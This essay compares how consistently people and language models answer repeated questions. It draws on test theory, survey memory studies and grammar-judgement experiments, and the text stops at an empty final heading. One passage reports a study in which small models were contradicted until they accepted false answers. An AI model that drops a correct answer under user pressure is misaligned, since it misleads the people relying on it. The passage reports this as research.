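# Why it is hard to compare how consistent people and AI models are

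## What a consistency comparison tries to measure

Consistency is how much the answers to one question agree when someone asks it more than once, whether or not the answers are correct. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often answer the same question differently on different occasions. When someone points this out, a natural reply is that people are inconsistent too. That may well be true, but testing it requires comparable measurements of people and models, which are surprisingly hard to get.

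*Same Question, Different Answers* (National Law Review, 2025) reports the results of running legal tasks 1,000 times each on four models of the time, under settings meant to keep the output steady. On complex tasks, the best model was 57% consistent, counting both the outcome and the reasoning. The article grants that "human decision-makers are inconsistent, too", and cites as evidence that judges' rulings correlate with their political views. A note adds a study of sentencing that put the expected gap between two typical judges at about 17%, or 4.9 months, in 1986–87. Both findings concern differences between judges. The human counterpart of running one model 1,000 times is one judge deciding the same case repeatedly, and neither finding measures how often that judge would rule differently. The article also argues that human inconsistency follows patterns tied to physical and psychological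 factors, while a model's is random noise. That may be true, but random noise in a judge's rulings can't be observed when the judge hears each case only once.

Nič (2026), in *Kahneman a chatbot*, reports a May 2023 interview in which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman observed that ChatGPT does not give exactly the same answer when asked twice, but added that it still has much less noise than human judgment. *Why AI Still Makes Unpredictable Decisions*, a page from the Singapore university NTU, uses "noise" both for two people deciding differently on the same information and for one person deciding differently at separate moments. A comparison of noise in models and people needs to specify which of these it means.

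### Repeating, rewording and agreeing

A retest puts the same question, in the same words, to the same person or model again to check whether the answer repeats. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, asked models each multiple-choice question ten times. Small open models typically answered 50% to 80% of the questions consistently, even when the settings allowed little randomness, and medium-sized ones seemed to do much better. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) covers both people and models. Both got each comprehension question three times in a shuffled list, and an answerer counted as stable on a question only if all three answers were right or all three were wrong.

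A consistency comparison can test whether a person or model keeps the same answer when a question's form changes but its meaning doesn't, as with a synonym, a typing error or a new order of options. Researchers call such a change a perturbation. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, cites work in which models' moral judgments shifted dramatically when the label "Case 1" became "(A)". Models can look better than that example suggests when their consistency is compared with people's. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) compared models' consistency across alternate forms of three questionnaires, on sexism, racism and morality, with the range found among people. Most models fell within the human range, though two small Gemma models fell below it on the racism questionnaire in all five runs.

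Do different answerers agree with each other? This is the question that the evidence about judges speaks to, and it is easy to mistake for the other two, because all of them end in a percentage. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) has figures of more than one kind. People and models compared research ideas, with ties allowed. When the researchers reversed the order of the two ideas, the model GPT-5.6 Sol kept its decision in at least 89% of comparisons. Two human annotators gave exactly the same verdict in 44%. Set side by side, those numbers make the people look hopeless, but one of them compares a model with itself and the other compares two people. The like-for-like partner of the 44% is the agreement between two different models, which was 82%. (Even the 44% needs care. The annotators avoided outright contradiction 90% of the time, so most of their disagreements were one person's preference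 against another's tie.)

Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the other two. A person can consistently give one answer to one wording of a question and the opposite answer to another wording. Two colleagues can each be consistent and still disagree with each other. Lin also separates repeated runs from reworded prompts, and adds stability across technical settings and versions of a model, which has no parallel in classical work on people. One could equally treat a new version as a new answerer, which would make stability across versions a form of agreement between answerers.

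More consistency is not always better. A lawyer presumably wants a research tool to be more consistent than a colleague, but a pollster who uses models in place of survey respondents wants them to vary about as much as respondents do. For that use, *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) proposes comparing a model's variation with the range people show when retested, so that a simulated person who is more consistent than real people also fails.

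### Mr. Brown and the wiped memory

Psychologists have long known what the ideal retest would be and that nobody could carry it out. The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld described it in 1959, and Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick retold it in their 1968 book on the statistics of mental tests. *Functional Thought Experiments* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2002) quotes the passage. An interviewer asks a Mr. Brown whether he is in favour of the United Nations, "washes his brains", and asks again, repeating this many times. Brown is unsure how he feels, so he sometimes answers yes and sometimes no. The interviewer then computes the share of yes answers.

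The washing is meant to make the answers independent, meaning that no answer influences the next. Suppose Brown leans towards yes seven times in ten. With his memory intact, he might answer no the first time, remember it, and stick to no for the other ninety-nine rounds. The interviewer would record 0% in favour, even though Brown's real leaning is 70%. A long series of dependent answers can be very regular and still carry little more information than the first answer.

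Lord and Novick needed this fantasy because of what they wanted to build on it. Classical test theory, the framework behind most psychological testing, splits every observed score X into a true score T and an error E:

X = T + E

*On the Unreliability of Test–Retest Reliability* defines a person's true score as the expected value of their scores over repeated, independent measurements, which is the average the scores would approach if the measurements continued forever. *Bias and precision in true‐score estimation* calls the distribution of these scores the propensity distribution. Its mean is the true score, and its variance is the within-person variation, or how much one person's answers differ from each other.

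The idea came from astronomy. An astronomer who measures a distant planet's position many times gets slightly different readings, can reasonably treat them as unrelated, and takes their average as the best estimate of where the planet is. But people remember earlier measurements, learn, tire and grow familiar with the procedure, so real repeated measurements of a person lack the independence that the theory relies on. This is why the thought experiment imagines washing the person's brain between measurements.

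"True" is an unfortunate word for the result, which has nothing to do with being correct. Borsboom's *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement* gives the example of a test that detects Alzheimer's disease in 80% of the patients who have it. If a positive result counts as 1 and a negative one as 0, a patient who certainly has the disease has a true score of 0.8, because that is the average over repeated tests.

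It also makes no sense to compare a human reliability of 0.8 directly with a model that gives the same answer 80% of the time. Reliability, the figure psychologists most often report, is defined in classical test theory as the variance of true scores in a group divided by the variance of observed scores. It therefore depends on how much people differ from one another as well as on how consistent each person is. If a group's true scores have a variance of 9 and the error variance is 1, reliability is 0.9. In a more uniform group, with a true-score variance of 1 and the same error variance, reliability is only 0.5, even though each person is just as consistent. Borsboom points out that reliability is zero by definition for a single person, because one person's true score does not vary.

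Borsboom doubts that the imaginary series is even coherent, because every repetition would have to take place at the same moment. The theory has to describe how a true score changes between two dates, so it needs a true score at each date. Brown would therefore have to be sent back in time, as well as have his memory wiped, between repetitions.

If everything about Brown and his surroundings is reset exactly, his answers can differ only if he has some bare randomness inside him, like a particle in quantum mechanics. If instead everything may vary, so that he answers in the jungle, under water and during a game of tennis, then "error" includes influences that nobody regards as accidental. Letting some things vary (a headache, noisy schoolchildren nearby) while others stay fixed looks more sensible, but then whoever designs the thought experiment decides what counts as error. This seems to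 be the most damaging of the objections, because it means the quantity is undefined until somebody lists what may change.

Borsboom also objects that every conceivable test has its own true score, so anyone who takes true scores to be real must accept that each person has infinitely many of them. A further objection is that the astronomers' assumption that errors average out to zero could be proved wrong by evidence, whereas Lord and Novick defined the true score so that errors average out to zero by definition. Borsboom concludes that a true score describes how someone would behave in an impossible situation and is best regarded as a fiction.

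Defenders of the theory accept much of this. Sijtsma and Pfadt (2021), in *Rejoinder*, agree that the series of repeated scores within one person is a "thought model" that experiments on people cannot produce, but they still consider it useful. They also point out that if someone did give the same score on every repetition, we couldn't rule out memory or practice as the cause.

Borsboom mentions another version of the story, from the psychologist William Rozeboom, in which we make many replicas of Brown and ask each one once. This avoids the washing, but it is no more practical with people than the first procedure.

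### How a language model answers

In normal use, a language model can give different answers to the same prompt, the text that somebody sends it. The model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It uses the prompt to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. TWiT's *Here's Why AI Sounds So Generic* (2026), an explainer from a podcast network, compares the draw to rolling weighted dice. If a prompt asks for a single yes or no, and the model's probabilities are 0.9 for yes and 0.1 for no, about one run in ten will produce a no.

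A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. At a temperature of 1, the software uses the model's probabilities as they are. At 0.5, it squares the odds, so nine-to-one odds of "yes" become eighty-one to one, and "yes" comes up almost 99% of the time. At 0, it picks the most likely token. Whoever runs the test can therefore make the same model look more or less consistent by changing the temperature. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that the setting with the highest reliability may be the least representative of how a model behaves in ordinary use.

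Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the answer depends on hundreds or thousands of random draws. The 0.9 is then the combined probability of all the lines of reasoning that end in yes, rather than the probability at any single step. The practical way to estimate it is to run the prompt many times and count how often the answer is yes.

None of these draws changes the model, because training has fixed its parameters, the numbers that determine its probabilities, and ordinary use does not alter them. The model's only record of a conversation is the text in its context, and a fresh context contains nothing of earlier questions and answers. Starting a fresh context therefore has almost the same effect as the brainwashing, though saved memories, silent updates and small irregularities in computer arithmetic can all interfere slightly. TWiT's presenter ran a small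 version of this test with GPT-6, asking for the capital of Australia in five temporary chats with saved memories switched off. GPT-6 answered Canberra each time.

Researchers do the same thing on a larger scale. *Dual Traits in Probabilistic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) treats a model's answer as a random variable and repeats each question until, with 99% confidence, the average is close to the expected value. That expected value is what Lord and Novick meant by a true score, now estimated from real repetitions. Lin recommends running 5 to 100 independent sessions, depending on how much the answers vary, or as many as it takes to reach a precision fixed in advance.

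Borsboom's hardest question, what varies between repetitions and what stays fixed, is also easier to answer for a model. The random draw varies, along with any small irregularities from the hardware, and the experimenter can list what stays fixed: the prompt, the settings and the version. But a model still has many true scores, one for each way of asking a question, because each wording has its own probability of yes. Repeating one prompt a thousand times therefore doesn't measure how the answers change when the question is reworded.

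Retesting also has different purposes for people and models, though both procedures are called test–retest reliability. With people, as Lin notes, it is usually meant to show whether a trait is stable over time, and the weeks between the two sessions are part of the design. With a model that keeps nothing between sessions, it shows how much the outputs vary for one input.

### Counting matches

Consistency can be expressed as a flip rate or as pairwise agreement. The flip rate is how often two answers to the same question, or to two versions of it, differ. Pairwise agreement is the chance that two randomly chosen answers to a question are the same. When both are calculated from the same pairs of answers, they add up to 100%.

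If an answerer says yes with probability 0.9, independently each time, two of its answers are both yes with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both no with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Pairwise agreement is therefore 82%, and the flip rate is 18%. The flip rate is nearly double the 10% of answers that are no, because either answer in a pair can be the only no. On a yes-or-no question, the long-run agreement of such an answerer cannot fall below 50%, the value for a fair coin, so 82% is less impressive than it sounds. Pairs of strangers from a large crowd would also agree 82% of the time if nine in ten people always said yes and the rest always said no, even though nobody in that crowd ever changes an answer.

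With longer answers, someone has to decide what counts as a match. TWiT's presenter also asked GPT-6, again in five fresh chats, for a short text cancelling dinner with a friend. Three replies used one phrase for the cancellation and two used another. Five replies make ten pairs. Four of the pairs match if a match means using the same phrase, which gives an agreement of 40%, but all ten match if it means telling the friend the same thing.

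Many researchers replace the yes-or-no match with a graded score. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) describes running one prompt eight times on the same paper, each time in a new context, and comparing all 28 pairs of outputs for textual similarity. The average score was 0.664, which does not mean that 66% of the pairs agreed. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) uses ten runs per prompt, scores whether the answers support one another in meaning, and counts a prompt as consistently answered if the score exceeds 0.5. By that rule, GPT 5.5 was consistent on 262 of 270 prompts, or 97%. If a similar cut-off were applied to pairwise agreement, the answerer that says yes nine times in ten would count as consistent on about 99 questions in 100, even though its flip rate is 18%.

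## Why people cannot be asked the same question afresh

A model asked the same question in ten fresh contexts has no access to its earlier answers, so the ten answers can be independent. A person asked the same question ten times will usually realise by the second or third time that they have seen it before. People may therefore seem consistent partly because they remember their earlier answers, and anyone comparing them with models needs to know how large this effect is.

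### What happens at a human retest

According to *Memory Effects in Online Panel Surveys* (Rettig and Struminskaya, 2023), people ideally answer a survey question by working out what it means, searching their memory for relevant information, forming a judgement and picking the option that fits. A second answer is independent of the first only if they repeat all these steps. Someone who recognises the question can skip most of them by recalling the old judgement, or can form a new judgement and then adjust it to match the old answer.

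People often do not seem to notice when a question is repeated. Hernández‐Alava and Pudney (2022), in *Mapping between EQ‐5D‐3L and EQ‐5D‐5L*, put two versions of a short health questionnaire into a British household survey, one with three answer levels per question and one with five. Respondents got one version about halfway through a 20-minute interview and the other about three-quarters of the way through, roughly five minutes later. Interviewers recorded how 863 of them reacted. About 77% of people under 35 did not appear to notice the repetition, compared with 57% of those aged 35 to 59 and just under 50% of those aged 60 and over. Older people probably did not have better memories, so they may have been more willing to mention the repetition. The two versions also differed slightly, which presumably made the repetition harder to notice.

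Seeing a question once can affect how people answer it again, even if they don't notice the repeat. In the same survey, the order of the two versions changed the answers, especially those about pain. Among people without a long-standing illness, those who had already seen the three-level version were more likely to report no pain on the five-level version than those who saw only the five-level version at the same point in the interview. Hernández‐Alava and Pudney suspect that the screen layout caused this. The shorter list of options fills only the upper part of the screen, which may have drawn people's attention to the upper part of the longer list even if they didn't remember their earlier answers.

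People who recall their earlier answer often want to stick to it. *Memory Effects in Repeated Survey Questions* (Schwarz, Revilla and Weber, 2020) cites work by Robert Cialdini and colleagues in which about half of the participants strongly preferred to be consistent. People who score higher on that preference also have higher test–retest reliability on questionnaires. A retest therefore partly measures how much someone likes to be consistent, rather than just how settled their opinion is.

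Practice can also change a person's answers when a question has a right answer or calls for a skill. Schwarz and colleagues mention a study of neuropsychological tests in which practice still affected scores 12 to 16 weeks later. Practice can lower the agreement between a person's first and last answers, because the last ones are better. It can also raise the agreement among the later answers, once the person has learned how to do the task.

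Memory can also make people less consistent. In experiments by the economists Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva, people knew they were facing the same choice several times in a row, and many deliberately varied their answers. Someone torn between two gambles may prefer to take each some of the time, as an investor spreads money over several shares. Suppose this person would pick each gamble half the time if asked afresh. Two independent answers would then agree 50% of the time, but if the person remembers the first choice and deliberately makes the other one, the two answers never agree. People have less reason to hedge on questions about opinions or grammar, so the pull towards repetition is probably stronger there.

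### Estimating how much memory contributes

In a computer lab at a Spanish university, Schwarz and colleagues measured people's tendency to repeat their earlier answers. The 115 participants, all students or former students, took a survey. The third question was how difficult or easy they find it to deal with important problems in their lives, on a scale from 0 to 10. About 20 minutes and 127 questions later, the researchers asked them whether they remembered their answer. Those who said yes then had to repeat it, and the others had to guess it.

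Overall, 60% gave exactly the same number as before. Some of them may not have remembered it, but repeated it because their opinion hadn't changed or by chance. To estimate the effect of memory, Schwarz and colleagues used a method from a 1990 Dutch study by Van Meurs and Saris. Of the participants who said they remembered their answer, 66% got the number right, compared with 49% of those who said they didn't. If stable opinions and lucky guesses are equally common in both groups, the difference of 17 percentage points is due to memory.

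Of the 115 participants, 76 said they remembered their answer, and about 50 of them were right. If these 76 had been right at the same rate as the other 39, about 37 would have been right. Memory therefore explains why about 13 people were right. They make up 17% of those who said they remembered, 11% of all participants, and 19% of the 69 who repeated their answer.

The estimate is also rough. With groups of 76 and 39 people, the usual 95% margin of error on the gap is about plus or minus 19 points, a range that includes both no memory effect and one twice as large. The assumption behind the subtraction may also be wrong. People with firm opinions probably remember their answers better and are less likely to change them, in which case some of the 17 points reflect firmness rather than memory. But as Schwarz and colleagues point out, some participants may have denied remembering to avoid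 a follow-up question, which would make the memory effect look smaller than it is.

Another problem is that the survey told participants to reproduce their old answer. In an ordinary retest, people may remember their old answer and still give a new one. The 17 points therefore measure how much people can remember, and only indirectly how much they let those memories influence their answers.

The Dutch study found a larger effect after a shorter interval. About nine minutes after the first answer, 70% of those who claimed to remember it were right about it, against 36% of those who didn't, a gap of 34 points. Van Meurs and Saris estimated that the effect would disappear after 24 minutes if the questions in between were on similar topics, and after 80 minutes if they were not. Schwarz and colleagues saw no such fading, as participants who took nearly 30 minutes repeated their answers about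 as often as those who took 11.

Half of the participants also spent a minute judging the grammar of sentences that reused fragments of the test question, a task meant to disrupt their memory of it. Afterwards 75% of this group claimed to remember their answer, compared with 58% of the others. The estimated memory effect was 26 points with the task and 10 without it, though a difference of that size could be chance in such a small sample. The task may instead have reminded people of the question.

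### Subtracting memory from the spread

These estimates show how many people memory affects. For a comparison with a model, it would be more useful to know how much one person's answers would vary if memory had no effect on them. Pombo, Brielmann and Pelli (2023) tried to calculate this in *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment*.

They had 50 people rate the beauty of 75 photographs by moving a slider between 1 and 7. Each photograph came with a short personal name, such as Liv or Fred. In one later round, participants rated the photographs again. In another they saw only the names, and had to rate each photograph from memory. The names-only round is meant to show how precise memory is on its own, so that its contribution to the repeated ratings can then come out:

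1/σ²(fresh) = 1/σ²(repeat) − 1/σ²(memory)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the differences between people's first and later ratings, roughly the size of a typical difference. The quantity 1/σ² measures precision, which is high when the differences are small. The formula treats a repeated rating as combining two sources of information, a fresh look at the photograph and a memory of the first time. If people combine the two optimally, giving more weight to the more precise one, the two precisions add up. Subtracting the precision of memory from the total then leaves the precision of the fresh look.

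With 75 photographs, σ was 0.91 for the repeated ratings. For ratings from memory it was 2.23, after a correction for participants who had only guessed which photograph went with a name. The calculation is then:

1/0.91² − 1/2.23² = 1.21 − 0.20 = 1.01

This gives a σ of 1.00 for the fresh look, so memory had reduced the typical difference from 1.00 to 0.91. The correction increases the standard deviation by 10% and the variance, which is its square, by about 20%. Pombo and colleagues mistakenly describe it as a 10% increase in variance.

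In another experiment, some participants went through the rounds with a single photograph at a time, and others with sets of about nine.

| Photographs in the set | σ, repeat | σ, memory | σ, fresh (estimated) | Increase in variance after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.52 | more than fourfold |
| 9 | 0.64 | 1.37 | 0.73 | about 30% |
| 75 | 0.91 | 2.23 | 1.00 | about 20% |

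The rounded figures in the first row give 0.47 for the fresh look, but the published value is 0.52. With a single photograph, people hardly changed their rating, and most of that consistency came from memory. Pombo and colleagues conclude that memory has little effect with nine or more items.

That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that people try to reproduce their first rating and make the best possible use of both memory and the photograph. If they weight the two in any other way, the correction is too large. In the extreme case, participants might ignore their memories and rate only what they see, and then 0.91 would need no correction.

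The correction may also be too small, because a name is a poor reminder of a photograph. Given a name and three photographs, participants picked the right photograph only 60% of the time, when guessing would give 33%. Even when they picked correctly, their first ratings explained only 2% of the variance in their ratings from memory. Seeing the photograph again surely brings back more than a name does. If memory with the photograph in view had a σ of 1.2 instead of 2.23, the estimate for the fresh look would be 1.40 instead of 1.00.

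The last rows of the table give another hint that some memory remains. The estimate of how much a fresh look at a photograph varies rises from 0.52 to 0.73 to 1.00 as the set grows. If the correction removed memory completely, the estimate should be about the same for a set of nine as for a set of 75. Pombo and colleagues suggest that people spread their attention more thinly over a larger set, and add that a larger set also means more time between ratings, but leftover memory would produce the same pattern.

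I would be wrong, in any case, to carry the "nine or more" rule over to questions with only two possible answers.

A yes-or-no answer is much easier to remember than a slider position, especially because these participants never saw their ratings as numbers.

### The influence of neighbouring items

A person's answer can also depend on what came just before it. In four further experiments, Pombo and colleagues had people rate 75 items and then rate them all twice more, once in the same order and once in a scrambled order. If neighbouring items affect ratings, the ratings should change more when the order changes.

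When people rated a varied set of photographs, the order in which they saw them made no significant difference. Order mattered more when the items resembled each other. When people judged how squashed ellipses looked, the typical difference between repeated ratings was 0.92 points if the order stayed the same and 1.03 if it was scrambled, or about a quarter more variance. Each extra point given to the preceding ellipse raised the rating of the current one by 0.22 points. There was a smaller effect of the same kind with photographs of one model from a single fashion shoot. Ratings of sunsets also leaned towards the preceding rating, but scrambling the order did not make them more variable.

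People look more consistent when a list of similar questions is repeated in the same order, because the surrounding questions influence each answer in the same way every time. Scrambling the list changes that influence, which makes their answers vary more. A model that gets each question in a fresh context isn't influenced by the other questions, so neither way of testing people is quite comparable.

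### Waiting until people forget

The obvious remedy is to wait longer before asking again. Rettig and Struminskaya tested how well people remember their answers after four months, using a German online panel whose members regularly answer surveys. In November 2018, respondents answered two questions about the environment on a scale from 0 to 10. In March 2019, 3,809 of them tried to repeat their answers.

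After four months, people claimed to remember their earlier answers in 31% of cases, and were right in 34% of those. When they said they did not remember, they were right in 27%. This 7-point gap compares with about 20 points for the same questions after 20 minutes in an earlier experiment. Since the 7 points apply only to the 31% of cases in which people claimed to remember, memory explains about 2% of all answers. Four months therefore seems long enough to remove most of the effect of memory.

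But much of the agreement had gone as well. After 20 minutes, people had repeated their exact answer in 61% of cases, and after four months they did so in 29%. Forgetting can't explain the whole drop. Even if everyone had claimed to remember after 20 minutes, memory would account for at most 20 of the 61 points on this method, leaving 41 for stable opinions and luck. After four months, only about 27 points are left for these. Some opinions had presumably changed, if only slightly, since people who said they did not remember were most often off by a single point. (Some respondents may also have been influenced by memories they weren't aware of, which this method would count as stable opinion.)

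When people are asked a question again after a few minutes, they may repeat their answer because they remember it. After a few months, a different answer may reflect a real change of mind. The survey methodologist Duane Alwin has suggested waiting two years to rule out memory, but many opinions will have changed by then. A language model doesn't have this problem if its version stays fixed, because its leanings don't change over time.

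There may be no interval long enough for people to forget their answers but short enough that what is being measured stays the same. Schwarz and colleagues cite a comparison of health questionnaires that people repeated after either two days or two weeks, with no significant difference in reliability. The researchers concluded that any interval in that range would do. But reliability would also be similar if memory faded and health changed too little to matter, or if memory was still strong at both intervals.

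With only two rounds of questions, nobody can tell real change from unreliable answers. A correlation of 0.6 between the rounds could mean that opinions stayed the same and people reported them unreliably, or that people reported them perfectly and opinions changed. A third round can separate the two, using a method that the sociologist David Heise published in 1969. Let ρ be the reliability of the answers, and let s₁₂ and s₂₃ be the correlations between people's true scores in successive rounds. The correlations between the observed answers are then:

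r₁₂ = ρ × s₁₂

r₂₃ = ρ × s₂₃

r₁₃ = ρ × s₁₂ × s₂₃

Multiplying the first two correlations and dividing by the third gives the reliability, ρ = r₁₂ × r₂₃ / r₁₃. This works because unreliability lowers all three correlations by the same factor, however far apart the rounds are, while real change accumulates and lowers the correlation between the first and third rounds the most. If neighbouring rounds correlate at 0.6, and the first and third at 0.45, reliability is 0.6 × 0.6 / 0.45 = 0.8, and the true scores of neighbouring rounds correlate at 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. If the answers have a variance of 4, error accounts for 20% of it, or 0.8, so error typically shifts a person's answers by about 0.9 points.

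The calculation assumes that answers are equally reliable in every round. It also assumes that a person's opinion in the third round depends on the first only through the second, which fails for people who abandon a view and later return to it. Finally, it assumes that errors in different rounds are independent, which can fail when people remember their earlier answers. The method can remove the effect of real changes in opinion, but it counts the effect of memory as reliability. If memory raised the correlation between neighbouring rounds from 0.6 to 0.66 and left the correlation between the first and third rounds unchanged, the estimated reliability would rise from 0.8 to 0.97.

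### Ten judgements in nine minutes

*Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy* (Dentella, Günther and Leivada, 2023) made one of the most direct comparisons between people and models. It used 80 English sentences, half of them grammatical, covering eight constructions. Three OpenAI models (two versions of GPT-3 and an early ChatGPT) judged each sentence ten times between November 2022 and February 2023.

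The 80 human participants also judged each of their sentences ten times, but each person saw only ten sentences, all of one construction. The repeated sentences and ten attention checks appeared in random order. Half the participants finished within about nine minutes, or five seconds per judgement. On average, the same sentence reappeared after about 50 seconds.

Dentella and colleagues measured stability in two ways. They counted oscillations, which are judgements that differ from the previous one on the same sentence, and deviations, which are the less common answers among the ten judgements of a sentence. Five yeses followed by five noes make one oscillation and five deviations, while strict alternation makes nine oscillations but still five deviations. The order of the answers means nothing if the answerer has no memory, and a fair coin would average 4.5 oscillations. Five yeses followed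 by five noes look more like a person who changed their mind once and then remembered their new answer, so counting oscillations in people partly measures their memory.

People had fewer oscillations and deviations than the models on ungrammatical sentences, but neither measure differed significantly on grammatical ones. The models answered yes about 75% of the time, which helped them on grammatical sentences and hurt them on ungrammatical ones.

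Dentella and colleagues also found that people switched answers less often over the ten repetitions of a sentence, while the models did not become any steadier. People's estimated odds of switching fell by about 15% with each repetition. The estimated difference between people and models was not statistically significant at the first presentation of a sentence.

The data don't settle whether people and models started out equally stable. An oscillation requires an earlier answer, so there are no data for the first presentation, and the estimate for it comes from extending the trend backwards. That estimate puts people's odds of switching at about half those of the models. Its 95% range runs from about a seventh of the models' odds to one and three-quarters times them, so the data are consistent with a large human advantage at the start or with none. A precise estimate was hardly possible with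 only three models. The evidence is firmer that people's advantage grew during the session.

Memory is one explanation for this growth, but Dentella and colleagues prefer another, that people converge on the correct answer as they see a sentence again. People's accuracy improved with repetition relative to the models', which supports this explanation to some extent because sticking to an earlier answer would not improve accuracy. If everyone in a group has an 80% chance of judging a sentence correctly and judges it afresh each time, they switch answers in 32% of repetitions. If they all stick to their first answer instead, they never switch, but their accuracy stays at 80%.

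Convergence probably relies on memory too. One of the ungrammatical sentences, a long one about a stolen trophy, is missing a verb. Someone who notices this on the fourth showing won't search for the verb again on the fifth. The best test would be to check whether people whose first answer was wrong mostly repeated it, which would suggest they simply remembered it, or mostly switched to the right answer and stayed there, which would suggest convergence. Both probably happened. Either way, the ten answers depend on each other, so they are not equivalent to ten independent draws from a model.

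The sentences also appeared in different contexts for people and models. People repeatedly saw ten sentences of the same construction, so they had many chances to compare a sentence that lacks a verb with one that has it. The models' prompts came from a shuffled pool of all eight constructions. The results of Pombo and colleagues suggest that similar neighbouring items are the most likely to influence an answer.

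Dentella and colleagues say that they shuffled the prompts and left the models on their default settings, but not whether each prompt started a new conversation. If it did, the models could not have become steadier with repetition, so the absence of a trend was to be expected. If many prompts shared a conversation, the models could draw on their earlier answers, and their situation was more like that of people than it appears. The accuracy figures give some reason to doubt that the prompts were separate. Separate draws from an unchanged model should show no trend except by chance, but one GPT-3 model became less accurate over the repetitions, and ChatGPT seemed to improve on ungrammatical sentences.

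### The replies and later tests

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) replied in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*. They tested models on the same sentences using minimal pairs, two sentences that differ only in the feature that makes one of them ungrammatical. They checked which sentence the model gave the higher probability instead of asking it for a verdict. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), which reviews the dispute, reports that models did perfectly or nearly so on most of the constructions. The exception was centre embedding, where one clause sits inside another, and people are close to chance on it too. The differences in probability also predicted people's judgements well.

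This is a strong objection to the claim that the models lacked grammatical knowledge, but it has much less to do with stability. A model's probabilities for a sentence are practically the same every time someone computes them, so there is no random draw and nothing to retest. The wavering that Dentella and colleagues observed arises when a model has to turn its probabilities into a yes or a no, and it still affects anyone who relies on a chatbot's answers.

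Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, object that using a model's probabilities applies different standards to people and models. They have a point, since the people had to give explicit judgements. But no human measurement corresponds to reading off a model's probabilities, so insisting on identical procedures means ignoring the more informative evidence about the model.

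A second experiment, reported in *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (Dentella, Günther and colleagues, 2024), asked seven models and 400 people simple questions about who had done what to whom, rather than about grammar. Each question came up three times, and answers counted as stable only if all three agreed. The fitted results, converted into percentages, show that people were stable on about 91% of questions and models on about 71% when they could answer at any length. When told to answer in a single word, people stayed at about 90% and models rose to about 80%, so changing the instructions halved the gap. The people again answered all three repetitions in one sitting, of about 13 minutes, so memory may account for some of the remaining gap.

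Goldberg, Rakshit and Hu dispute the scoring of that experiment. They recoded the models' longer answers and concluded that the original coding had underestimated the models. They also found that people and models both struggle with actions that may be mutual. For example, if Molly kissed Donna, it is not obvious whether Molly was kissed. GPT-4o's judgements of grammar could match those of either ordinary speakers or experts, depending on how the prompt framed the task.

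*Language in Vivo vs. in Silico* (2024) tested grammar judgements again to see whether larger models are more accurate and more stable when a prompt is repeated. It concluded that size matters but that larger models still fall short of people. All of these tests used models from 2024 or earlier, so their figures are a poor guide to current models. GPT 5.5, for instance, was consistent on 97% of security and privacy prompts, though the rule for counting answers as consistent was lenient. If someone repeated the grammar experiment today, the models might well be more consistent than people, but the human figures would still be affected by participants seeing each sentence ten times in nine minutes.

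## What resetting a model removes and what it leaves

People cannot erase their memory of an earlier answer, but a model can start each time from an empty context. Milička (2024), in *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models*, counts this as an advantage of studying models. But a reset clears only the conversation. The model's training, the provider's software and the hardware stay in place, and each can affect how consistent the model looks.

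### A new draw from the same distribution

In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) describe each fresh run as a random draw from a single distribution determined by the model's parameters, its settings and the text in its context. As long as all three stay fixed, no draw affects the next. The context may include hidden instructions from the provider.

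A fresh context removes the user's pressure, the model's own wrong answer and the rest of the discussion together, so Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, call it a "composite reset". They picked factual questions that a model answered correctly in two wordings, contradicted it for up to four turns until it accepted a false answer, and then asked again. Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, answered correctly in 8% of 300 cases in the same conversation and 89% in a fresh one. The final question was worded differently in the two conditions, but a comparison with identical wording gave similar results, with 16 of 46 answers correct after the full conversation and 42 of 46 after a neutral one. Another small model, R1-Distill-Qwen 7B, did worse in the fresh context, with 87% correct against 100% in the same conversation. Because the reset removes everything at once, we can't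 tell from Llama's recovery how much its own wrong answer alone contributed to its errors in the original conversation.

### Answers learned in training

A reset leaves the model's parameters unchanged, and they may contain the test. Published questionnaires, exam questions and famous moral dilemmas are all over the internet, often with their usual answers, and Milička notes that outsiders cannot find out what a proprietary model was trained on. If a model has memorised an answer, it will give that answer in nearly every run, however often someone clears the context. Similarly, erasing Mr. Brown's memory of the interviews would not change an answer he had learned by heart years before the first one.

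People also know some answers by heart, and nobody would call it a memory effect if someone said 56 each time they multiplied 7 by 8. But when a test is meant to measure fresh judgement, and its questions are new to the people but familiar to the model, memorisation makes the model look more consistent than it would be on new questions of the same kind.

Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, checked whether models had memorised the letters of correct answers. They gave seven models about 360 multiple-choice questions twice, the second time with the options in a new order. A model that had memorised only the letter would do worse once that letter stood for a different option. GPT-6 Luna got 77.5% right in the original order and 79.2% in the new one, and no model's accuracy shifted by more than about two points. The models evidently did not rely much on memorised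 letters, but they may still have memorised the wording of the correct option, which reordering does not change.

New questions are a better safeguard. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, rewrote two standard personality questionnaires to suit language models, so that "Is depressed, blue" became "Focuses on negative aspects". Answers to the new items varied about as much as answers to the old ones. Familiarity with the published wording therefore probably wasn't making the answers much more consistent in this case, though the new items stayed close to the originals and the researchers didn't rewrite them to test this.

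### Products, updates and the time of day

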